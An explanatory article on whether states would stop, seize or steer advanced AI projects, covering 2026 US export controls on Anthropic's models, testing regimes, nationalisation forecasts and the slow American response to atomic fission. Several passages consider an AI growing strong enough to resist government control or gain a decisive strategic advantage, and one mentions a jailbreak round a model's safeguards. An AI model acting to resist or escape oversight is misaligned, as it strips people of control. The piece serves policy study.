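# Would governments intervene against an advanced AI project?

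## What the question asks and where it comes from

Government intervention against an AI project is the use of state power to stop, seize, steer or sabotage an effort to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). People who work on AI policy disagree about whether states would intervene, and how early. Suppose a company in California announces that it is a year away from a system that could outthink any government. The US government could ignore the announcement, ask to test the system, forbid its release or take over the company. The Chinese, British and Russian governments would have no legal authority over the company, but they could bargain, spy, sabotage, bomb or do nothing. People who forecast how advanced AI will arrive often take one of these responses for granted.

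The company in this example runs a *project*, meaning an organised effort by a company, a state or a group of states to build AI more capable than any that exists. The United States is its *home state*, the state with legal authority over it. Every other state is a *foreign state*, whether rival or ally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already run such projects, and their best models are *frontier models*, the most capable at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

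Governments might care about an advanced AI project because it could provide what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a lead is that large. Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's work, commenting under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), disagreed about whether the United States had such a lead in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. If people still disagree about this case seventy years later, officials will have to guess when they judge a project that is still under way.

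### What counts as intervention

An *intervention* is an act by a state that changes who controls a project, what it may build or release, or whether it continues, against the wishes of those running it. It can range from a polite request to an air strike. The project's home state can take any of the first eight steps below. A foreign state can take only the last three, unless it controls a supplier of something vital, such as chips, and can cut the project off.

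| Step | What the state does | When it is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Officials ask a company to delay or narrow a release | When a refusal would bring a penalty |
| Testing | Government staff examine a model before release | When the company cannot decline |
| Licensing | The law forbids release without approval | When the regulator refuses, or makes the company change the model |
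| Access limits | The state bars some users, such as foreigners | When the company objects |
| Forced contracts | The state compels a company to supply a model, or to supply it on the state's terms | Always |
| Equity | The state acquires shares | When the owners are unwilling and the shares bring votes or a veto |
| Seizure | The state takes ownership or full control (*nationalisation*) | Unless those in charge want it |
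| Closure | The state orders the work to end | Unless those in charge want it |
| Espionage | A foreign state steals plans or copies a model | When the theft ends the project's sole control of its model |
| Sabotage | A foreign state secretly corrupts code or damages equipment | Always |
| Attack | A foreign state uses open force on data centres or staff | Always |

The order is approximate because an access limit that takes a product off the market overnight can hurt a company more than a government shareholding does.

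Most of what governments do to companies falls outside the definition. Ordinary regulation, on privacy or workplace safety for example, sets general conditions that any firm in the industry can meet and keep operating. An intervention decides something about the project itself. A company's dislike of a rule is not enough to make it an intervention, because companies often dislike ordinary regulation too. Licensing is a borderline case, because a licensing law gives the regulator a power to intervene that it may not use. Subsidies and purchases fall outside the definition because the company agrees to them.

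Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, would define intervention much more broadly. Kalash argues that outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on state contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes. On that view, it has already begun. Kalash has a point about dependence, since a company that relies on public money and public computing power will find it hard to refuse the government later. But under so wide a definition, nearly every state with an AI industry would already be intervening, which would settle the question before anyone had looked at the evidence. It seems more useful to treat subsidies and purchases as sources of leverage, and as possible steps towards *soft nationalisation*, in which state control grows without a full takeover. Intervention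 then begins when officials use that leverage to get something the company would otherwise have refused.

### Three hard cases

Officials can make an officially voluntary review hard to refuse. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Ten days later the government used export controls to force Anthropic's two best models off the market. Later that month officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had cleared, and OpenAI agreed.

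Accounts differ on whether that was an intervention. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary. It also quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. A White House official disagreed with that sort of description, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026), and pointed to the clause on mandatory licensing in Trump's order. The clause is narrower than the official implied. It provides only that nothing in its own section of the order authorises a licensing requirement, and it leaves export-control law unchanged.

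To judge whether the request counts as an intervention, a fair test is whether the company would have agreed if officials could not have punished a refusal. OpenAI wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", and its executives had just seen a rival lose its best products in an evening. The request was therefore probably a mild intervention. But OpenAI's leaders may also have shared the government's worry about hacking, and outsiders cannot know what they would have chosen if they had been freer to refuse.

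Share purchases raise a different difficulty, because the company may be glad to sell. OpenAI even discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, according to Ziady (2026) in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. Under the proposal, other American AI companies would give up similar stakes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*.

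The offer does not appear to be an intervention, because the company proposed it and a 5% holding would not by itself let officials decide anything. Political pressure weakens the first reason, since a company that gives up shares to avoid something worse is hardly acting willingly, but the second still holds. The deal would become an intervention if it included a board seat, a veto or a large block of votes that the owners had not wanted to grant. The same scheme could also be a good deal for OpenAI and an imposition on Anthropic, Google or Meta, whose willingness to join was unclear.

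A takeover could also bring superintelligence sooner, because a government that fears losing a race might seize a company to give it more money, more chips and better protection against spies. This would still be an intervention if the company's leaders objected, because control would have changed hands, but not if they welcomed it. Some leaders might welcome it. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think this very likely on the current trajectory.

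Whether governments would intervene is a separate question from whether they would slow AI down, so a prediction of nationalisation gives little reason to hope for a slowdown. The company's consent to a takeover may also matter much less abroad than at home, because either way a foreign state sees another government owning the most powerful AI in the world.

### Acting on belief

Officials act on what they believe about a project, and they can be wrong. They may dismiss a truthful announcement as marketing and miss a real project, or believe marketing and attack a harmless one. Companies make the judgement harder because the claims that attract investors are much the same as those that would alarm a defence ministry.

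The order against Anthropic is the closest real example of a dispute over such a belief. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a method of getting round the model's safeguards. Its staff reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company called the order a misunderstanding.

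Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the danger down. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. That outcome is equally consistent with a false alarm and with a real weakness that engineers then repaired. Either way, officials acted because of what they thought the model would let an attacker do, and they did so before they and the company had agreed on the facts.

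### From Vinge to the present

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave an early answer to whether governments could stop superintelligence at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA in March 1993. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), drew on I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and thought progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

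Vinge's argument is about bans and does not show that governments would leave projects alone. A government that accepted it would have a reason to take over its country's AI companies and push them to go faster. Vinge also assumed, without much argument, that states could not agree to stop together and monitor one another well enough for the agreement to hold. A less discussed prediction of his was that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, which would leave officials very little time to react.

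Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that once respected scientists thought superintelligence was near, intelligence agencies would probably start watching the relevant researchers, and a state could promptly nationalise a promising project. Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, found this politically naive, mainly because it assumed that technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security apparatus. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in KatjaGrace's reading group, leaned towards Bostrom's view. He thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that such a firm could start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

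All this stayed hypothetical until companies began to say they were building AGI. Governments at first treated them much like other technology firms. Some observers found this odd, because officials would have reacted more strongly to a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal. By early 2026, industry leaders were discussing nationalisation in public. According to Futurism, Alex Karp, who heads the software company Palantir, told his peers that they would bring about nationalisation if they took everyone's white-collar jobs and snubbed the military.

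As of December 2026, American oversight of advanced AI is still largely voluntary in form. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That same month, Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed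 heavily on their choice. Three bills, one of them still a discussion draft, would give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring approval before the release of any advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

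## The argument that governments will step in

Many people who study advanced AI expect governments to intervene whether or not Congress passes any of these bills. Their reasoning is that a company is about to build something more powerful than an army, that the state already has an army, and that the state will therefore take charge. Anyone who reasons this way accepts five claims about the officials involved:

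1. They notice the project.
2. They believe it matters.
3. They want to intervene.
4. They are able to intervene.
5. They do so in time, before the AI is strong enough to resist them or has spread too widely for anyone to control.

If any of these claims is false, the intervention fails or never happens. The claims can also hold for one state and not another, since a foreign state may want to intervene when the home state does not. Most people who make the argument mean the home state, usually the United States.

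### Four predictions

In 2014, Bostrom predicted prompt nationalisation only if leading scientists first came to expect superintelligence soon. According to KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter, he also warned that the authorities might not notice, for instance because firms and academics fought any suggestion that their research was dangerous.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks a much smaller intervention would suffice. In *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he agrees with sceptics that nationalisation is unlikely. He thinks it would be enough for "a couple of guys with guns" to tell the company that the government wants a say in every consequential decision. His longer essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), describes a gentler start. Two visitors ask to follow the company's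 progress, and add that nobody would enjoy the circus of involving Congress or the President. The government takes formal control later, if AGI looks close. Herd says he is not an expert on government or law, and he leaves open whether officials would act soon enough.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest forecast. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone liked it. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, or to enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud-computing firms, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work with the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. No such merger had happened by December 2026, though his deadline has not passed. His forecast could also come true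 without a government intervention, since a merger that the companies' leaders welcomed would not count as one.

*AGI and World Government* (2026) is a work in progress from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It predicts that if a private company runs the first AGI project, the company's home government will step in and create a government-led project "in haste" and without other countries. The government starts with far more hard power than the company, can watch what it does, and can take over or threaten to once the company is clearly becoming very powerful. The paper gives this prediction as one reason to plan a multilateral project beforehand.

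### Noticing

Bostrom pointed out that an agency that only wants to track the leading project can watch the few projects with the most resources. That fits the present industry well, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are already well known. Officials are much more likely to miss how far a company has progressed than to miss the company itself.

The companies' strongest models are unreleased. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then removed from the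 published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). If full-time specialists were surprised, an official who relies on public announcements could easily be months behind.

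But officials do not have to rely on public announcements, because they can ask for a briefing, and a company that depends on their goodwill will usually give one. One person who replied to Herd suggested that government involvement might just mean companies appointing board members like Paul Nakasone, the former head of the US National Security Agency, who joined OpenAI's board. Herd accepted this as the minimum he had in mind. A determined chief executive could still pretend to cooperate while hiding progress, but Herd thinks this would fail because the staff and leadership would remain subject to the government where they live. The home state is therefore almost certain to notice that a project exists, but it is less clear how quickly officials would learn of a sudden advance.

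### Believing

Bostrom's condition is that leading scientists share a common belief, which may not happen until superintelligence already exists. In November 2026 experts still disagreed about what current models can do, let alone future ones. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the best-known measurements of AI progress badly overstate how well AI does real research work. Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and reality is growing every month. Officials who would rather wait can easily find well-informed people who recommend waiting.

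The terms a government uses for AI are a poor guide to what its officials believe about it. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as reported in CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI*. The order renamed a technology that agencies already dealt with, so it is not evidence that anyone in them expects machines to outthink the government.

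Aschenbrenner replies that people who ignore a forecast can still react strongly to an event. He recalls that in early March 2020, New York's mayor was still dismissing fears of Covid and telling people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. He expects a similar reaction to AI after a frightening event, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading companies. But hospitals were already filling up by the time governments acted on Covid, and AI may not cause such a visible disaster while there is still time to act.

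A better reply is that officials can act without believing in superintelligence. The order against Anthropic in June rested on a fear of hacking, which any security official understands. But officials with a narrow concern tend to respond narrowly. If they see a dangerous hacking tool, they will restrict access to it, and may have no interest in who controls the project that made it. Belief in something like superintelligence seems necessary for a government takeover, but not for the milder steps.

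Some critics think that forecasts like Aschenbrenner's help create the belief they predict. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his account "performative" because describing AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Herd treats publicity as a possible lever, one of the few available to people who already worry about AGI. If they are right, the prediction of intervention becomes more accurate as more officials read it. A government project in 2028 would then be weaker evidence that Aschenbrenner understood governments, because he might have helped bring it about.

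### Wanting

Officials who notice the project and believe it matters may help it by treating its developer as a *national champion*, a company that a government promotes because it sees the company's success as the nation's own. If AI will determine which country leads the world, the government of the leading country has good reason to give its AI companies land, electricity, contracts and protection from foreign rivals, and to keep its own regulators away from them.

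When Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed proposals to pace AI development so that safety work could keep up, Trump rejected the idea and pointed to China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to CoinGape. Asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" and praised its deal with the chipmaker Intel. The government had supported Intel by investing $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and no seat on the board.

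The money committed to AI gives officials another reason not to intervene. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that calls for licensing of frontier AI. The article warns that these commitments will discourage the company from pausing. They would presumably discourage the government too, since closing Anthropic would also hurt the firms that build its data centres and supply its chips.

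A government may also be content to remain a customer. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner written a month after his essay, accepts that AGI is coming and that armies will need it, but denies that a government takeover follows. Armies also need electricity and steel, which governments mostly buy from private firms, keeping only the last few steps of making a weapon secret. If AGI is a general input, or "intelligence on tap", officials can buy it and keep what they do with it secret. The reply concedes that governments would fight for exclusive access to a single system that could do anything on command.

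One commenter on the essay explained that the comparison with electricity fails because a spy who copies a finished frontier model skips the hard step of assembling the chips and training it. A government that wants to keep its country's lead therefore has to protect the model. That probably means vetting employees, restricting whom they may talk to and posting guards, which the company may not welcome. In this way, a government can move from supporting a champion to controlling it without any official becoming hostile to it. Aschenbrenner expects this kind of takeover, in which the government takes charge because it wants to win the race.

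Even an administration that promises never to stifle the industry issued the June order against Anthropic. Officials who want to help AI companies in general can still act against a specific product, although they may relent sooner.

Carrigan's charge that Bostrom is politically naive matters most here. If technology firms already work closely with the security agencies, those agencies should notice a project sooner and have more leverage over it. But they would also have less reason to seize a company whose products they can already use. This is a good objection to the claim that governments would quickly nationalise a project, but a much weaker one to Herd's prediction that officials will insist on a say.

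Politicians can find support for intervening or for staying out. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer sees today's calls for control as a repeat of those made in every major technological revolution. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Spencer Ackerman likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of it. Whether American officials want to intervene may depend a good deal on who wins the next presidential election.

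### Being able

A state can send armed officers to a company's offices and data centres, and the company has no comparable force. Herd regards this monopoly on force as nearly decisive. He thinks a company that moves abroad only changes which government's armed men will take control. He also thinks existing American law is sufficient for intervention, although he relied partly on AI chatbots for his legal research. Few people doubt that the US government could close a data centre if its leaders were determined to.

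One person who replied to Herd doubted that governments would dare to intervene, because technology companies decide what voters see and could quietly favour a politician's opponents. These companies also carry the messages that officials would have to use to plan a takeover. Herd answered that this might apply to Google and Meta, but that OpenAI and Anthropic do not control the media. His answer was reasonable at the time, but it depends on chatbots not becoming a main source of news. The objection also gets stronger as AI improves, because a company with a superintelligence would presumably be better at persuasion and at detecting plots than any firm today.

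Control of one company may not achieve much, either. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* imagined a government taking down the first project to succeed and everyone else catching up within a year, because the methods, older models and chips are already widely available.

It is also easier for a government to stop a project than to run it. Officers can empty a building in an afternoon, but they cannot make several hundred researchers do good work for an employer they did not choose. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he defends it as better than leaving superintelligence to start-ups. The home state is therefore very capable of closing a project and somewhat less capable of taking over a working one, but it is doubtful that it could keep the technology from spreading.

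### Acting in time

METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model may finish in minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

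If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over a delay of *t* months, or about tenfold over a year. The table applies this formula to some official delays, assuming the trend continues.

| Delay | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The longest early access to a new model under Trump's June order | 1.2 times |
| 100 days | From that order to 10 September, when the testing framework was still unpublished | 1.9 times |
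| 18 months | A law that takes this long to pass and come into force | 32 times |
| 2 years | Roughly the gap between Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt and the full American bomb effort | 100 times |

A legislature that starts writing a law for today's models could easily finish long after they are obsolete. Governments can issue orders under existing law much faster, as Anthropic found in June. Those that want to act in time will therefore probably use their existing powers first and write the law afterwards, which is the hasty takeover that Forethought expects.

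A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean tenfold more power. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with a clear measure of success, and METR warns that real jobs are messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports weaker results from inside a company. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far short of an even chance at 27-hour tasks, and people remained central to the work. But the agents were improving quickly. In March they completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. AI capability may therefore be much lower than METR's chart implies, but it still looks to be improving fast compared with the pace at which legislatures act.

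Even a government that can act fast needs a reason to act, and that reason may come too late. The commenter who worried about others catching up described two scenarios. In the first, AI can do many ordinary jobs long before it can do AI research. The economic upheaval alarms governments, and they have years to take control of the large computing clusters. In the second, the first AI that seriously alarms governments can already do AI research, and superintelligence follows within a year or two.

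Evidence from late 2026 points at least partly towards the second. According to Infobae, METR attributes roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, although it considers that figure very uncertain. But the US government did not wait for either kind of AI before it acted in June. There is also some force in Herd's reply to the commenter that he found it hard to believe a government would stand aside once it could see human-level systems. In KatjaGrace's reading group, Christiano thought the danger lay in a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities. Officials have a reasonable chance of acting in time if progress is merely fast, but probably not if it jumps.

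### Combining the chances

The rough numbers below are purely illustrative, but they help to show how much the doubtful claims matter. Each is the chance that a claim holds if all those above it do, so multiplying them is valid.

| Claim | Cautious guess | More confident guess |
|---|---|---|
| Officials notice | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| They believe it matters | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| They want to intervene | 0.8 | 0.8 |
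| They are able to | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| They act in time | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All five | about 23% | about 55% |

In the cautious column, each claim is more likely true than false, but the whole argument has less than a one in four chance of being right. The columns differ only in their estimates for belief and timing, and those differences more than double the result. Anyone trying to improve a forecast of intervention should therefore probably study those two before looking further into whether a government could overpower a company.

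Someone who expects governments to intervene can object that they get more than one chance, since each new model, leak or accident is another opportunity and only one attempt has to succeed. With three independent chances at 23.3% each, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.233)³, or about 55%. This raises the estimate by as much as the more confident guesses did.

In practice, however, the opportunities are not independent, because the same president, agencies and advisers may face all three. Suppose that half of all possible governments would never intervene and the other half would do so 46% of the time at each opportunity. The average chance at each opportunity is still 23%, but the chance of at least one intervention across all three is only about 42%. Experience could instead raise the later chances, since officials who were unprepared once may prepare for the next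 model. The later opportunities may also be worse, because the project is stronger each time.

The result also depends on what "intervene" means. Whether officials notice a project and believe it matters are questions of fact. Whether they want to intervene and are able to depends on the specific act, because officials may be eager to demand a test but horrified by the idea of running a company. Whether they act in time is partly factual too, but it also depends on their goal, because the deadline for keeping a model from criminals differs from the deadline for preventing a decisive strategic advantage.

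If the cautious guesses for noticing, belief and timing stay the same, the total depends on what counts as intervention. For insisting on a say in the project, wanting might rise to 0.95 and ability to 0.98, which gives a total of about 30%. For seizing the project, wanting might be 0.3 and ability 0.7, which gives about 7%. Even 30% is probably too low for the milder act, since it requires less belief and less time. By that standard, the US government already intervened in June 2026. Herd expects government control, while *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* does not predict a takeover, but both describe full nationalisation as unlikely. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about which acts count as intervention.

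## Why official attention to AI is hard to predict

Whether officials act in time depends largely on *official attention*. A project has official attention when the officials able to act know about it, believe it matters and treat it as urgent. If any of these conditions is missing, the government will probably do nothing.

Officials may fail to act on an advanced AI project because they don't know about it, don't believe what it implies, or give other problems priority. Suppose a company trains a model that can do most of its researchers' work, and keeps it for internal use. If nobody outside the company knows the model exists, the minister responsible for technology has no reason to act, even if she would drop everything for such a model. If government testers try the model and send her an accurate report, she may take it for another impressive score of the kind companies advertise every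 month. Or she may accept that the company could soon be more powerful than her government, but put off a meeting until spring because she is occupied with a war and an election in eight weeks.

A minister may do nothing about AI because she lacks information, is sceptical about it, or gives it low priority. These cases look the same from outside, but a forecaster should expect her to respond differently in each. One good briefing can supply the missing information, and a single bad headline can change her priorities overnight, but a sceptic may take years to change her mind. The three causes also affect each other, since a government that gives AI low priority will not pay for the staff who could inform it.

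### What officials can see

Outsiders can see much of an AI project. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and its power connection and cooling equipment give a rough idea of how much computing it can do. Chip makers publish their sales, job advertisements show which skills a company wants, and anyone can try a model once it is released.

Apart from the released models, these all measure what goes into a project. Somebody who knows how many chips a company owns does not know whether its latest training run worked, how capable its unreleased models are, or how much of its research those models now do. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

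The US government sees unreleased models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can also find capabilities the safeguards would normally block. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024, so all five major American developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

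The centre itself is weak and has no permanent basis in law. In April the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job; Tom's Hardware links this to White House concern about his past work at Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic's reported computing commitments average about $52 billion a year, about 5,000 times the centre's budget.

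In October the administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told Associated Press that politicians might now alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. Both could happen. The president is more likely to hear about a dangerous model if the officials work in the White House, but staff who fear for their jobs may be less frank about it.

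Companies also have some legal duties to report. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required them to share safety data with the federal government, but Trump repealed it within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The main duties now come from the European Union and two American states.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
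|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model that has reached, or will reach, 10²⁵ computing operations in training | Two weeks |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models | Normally every three months |
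| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The European duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's, as amended, takes effect in January 2027.

California's duty to report on internal use is the most relevant to a secret advance, because it covers models the public has never seen. But the company writes the assessment itself and sends a summary to the state's emergency services office, which has no power over export controls or defence contracts. Officials learn from the European notice how much computing went into a model, but rather little about what it can do.

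Intelligence agencies could fill some of these gaps. American law restricts their spying on American companies, so at home they mainly contribute expertise. They face fewer legal limits abroad, but a rival's unreleased models are much harder to assess than its data centres. Former employees who speak out are another, less predictable source of information.

### The slow start of the atomic bomb

Officials can have good information about a technology for years before they do much about it. The American response to nuclear fission is probably the best-known case.

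The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. The letter described a bomb that might destroy a whole port but might also be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, agreed to deliver it. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Sachs did not get to explain the letter to the president until 11 October. Roosevelt then told an aide that the matter required action.

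Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee under Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of the agency that now houses CAISI. When the committee met on 21 October, the army's representative doubted that new weapons decided wars. The physicists asked for $6,000, mostly to buy graphite for experiments. In November the committee reported to Roosevelt that a bomb was possible but unproven, and his staff kept the report on file. The physicists received the money early in 1940.

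The next advance came in Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only a kilogram or so of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, where others had imagined tons of ordinary uranium. The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check this. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

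The British sent their minutes and reports to Briggs and heard nothing back. In late August Mark Oliphant, a member of the MAUD Committee, flew to the United States to find out why. Briggs had put the papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American defence research since June 1940, had learned of the British conclusions by another route in July, so the safe does not explain the whole delay. But Oliphant went round the country urging leading American physicists to press for a bomb, and on 9 October 1941, nearly two years after Sachs's visit, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost. On 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the programme's leaders gave the physicists their assignments for an all-out effort. The government, which had approved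 roughly $300,000 of uranium research by then, eventually spent about $2 billion on the bomb.

Einstein's letter reached the president within ten weeks of being signed, so the early delay came mostly from doubt that a bomb was feasible. That doubt was fairly reasonable, because many good physicists thought a usable bomb unlikely before Frisch and Peierls did their calculation. The MAUD Committee persuaded people by estimating the bomb's weight, its cost and when it could be ready. After July 1941 the problem was more that the work had low priority, and an official who did not pass on the information made this worse. A forecaster who knew in November 1939 that Einstein had personally warned the president would have expected the government to commit far more than $6,000. Anyone who then assumed that the government would continue to do so little would have failed to predict the largest weapons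 programme in history.

People seldom act on early warnings. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases in which people acted on a severe and complex problem long before it arrived, with little feedback or scientific support. It found no clear new examples. Szilard's case scored highest, at 7.24 out of 10. The scores are rough because one researcher spent only about half an hour on each new case.

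People remember Szilard's warning because he was right. But officials also hear from companies that plan to colonise Mars, replace national currencies or supply almost free energy from nuclear fusion, and officials who ignored such promises have so far lost little. An official who treats AGI as another such promise is following a rule that usually works.

The atomic bomb could not get far without government money, so official inattention delayed the technology as well as the response to it. AI companies have private money, so if officials take two years to decide what to do about a project, it will keep advancing during that time.

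### The American turn of 2026

In June 2025, a year before the US government began restricting models, the White House "AI czar" was mocking people who worried about them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who then held the post, said a "doomer cult" wanted restrictive regulation, according to *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* (Struyk, 2025). He also thought that China was only three to six months behind and that AI was a national-security priority. The White House was already paying plenty of attention to AI, but as a race to win, and few people there seem to have regarded American companies' own models as a danger.

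That changed in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software security flaws without human help. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release publicly. Within a month it had alarmed governments, banks and utility companies, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By May the administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of new models before release. Officials later made the draft order voluntary, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*. Under the draft, companies would give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release.

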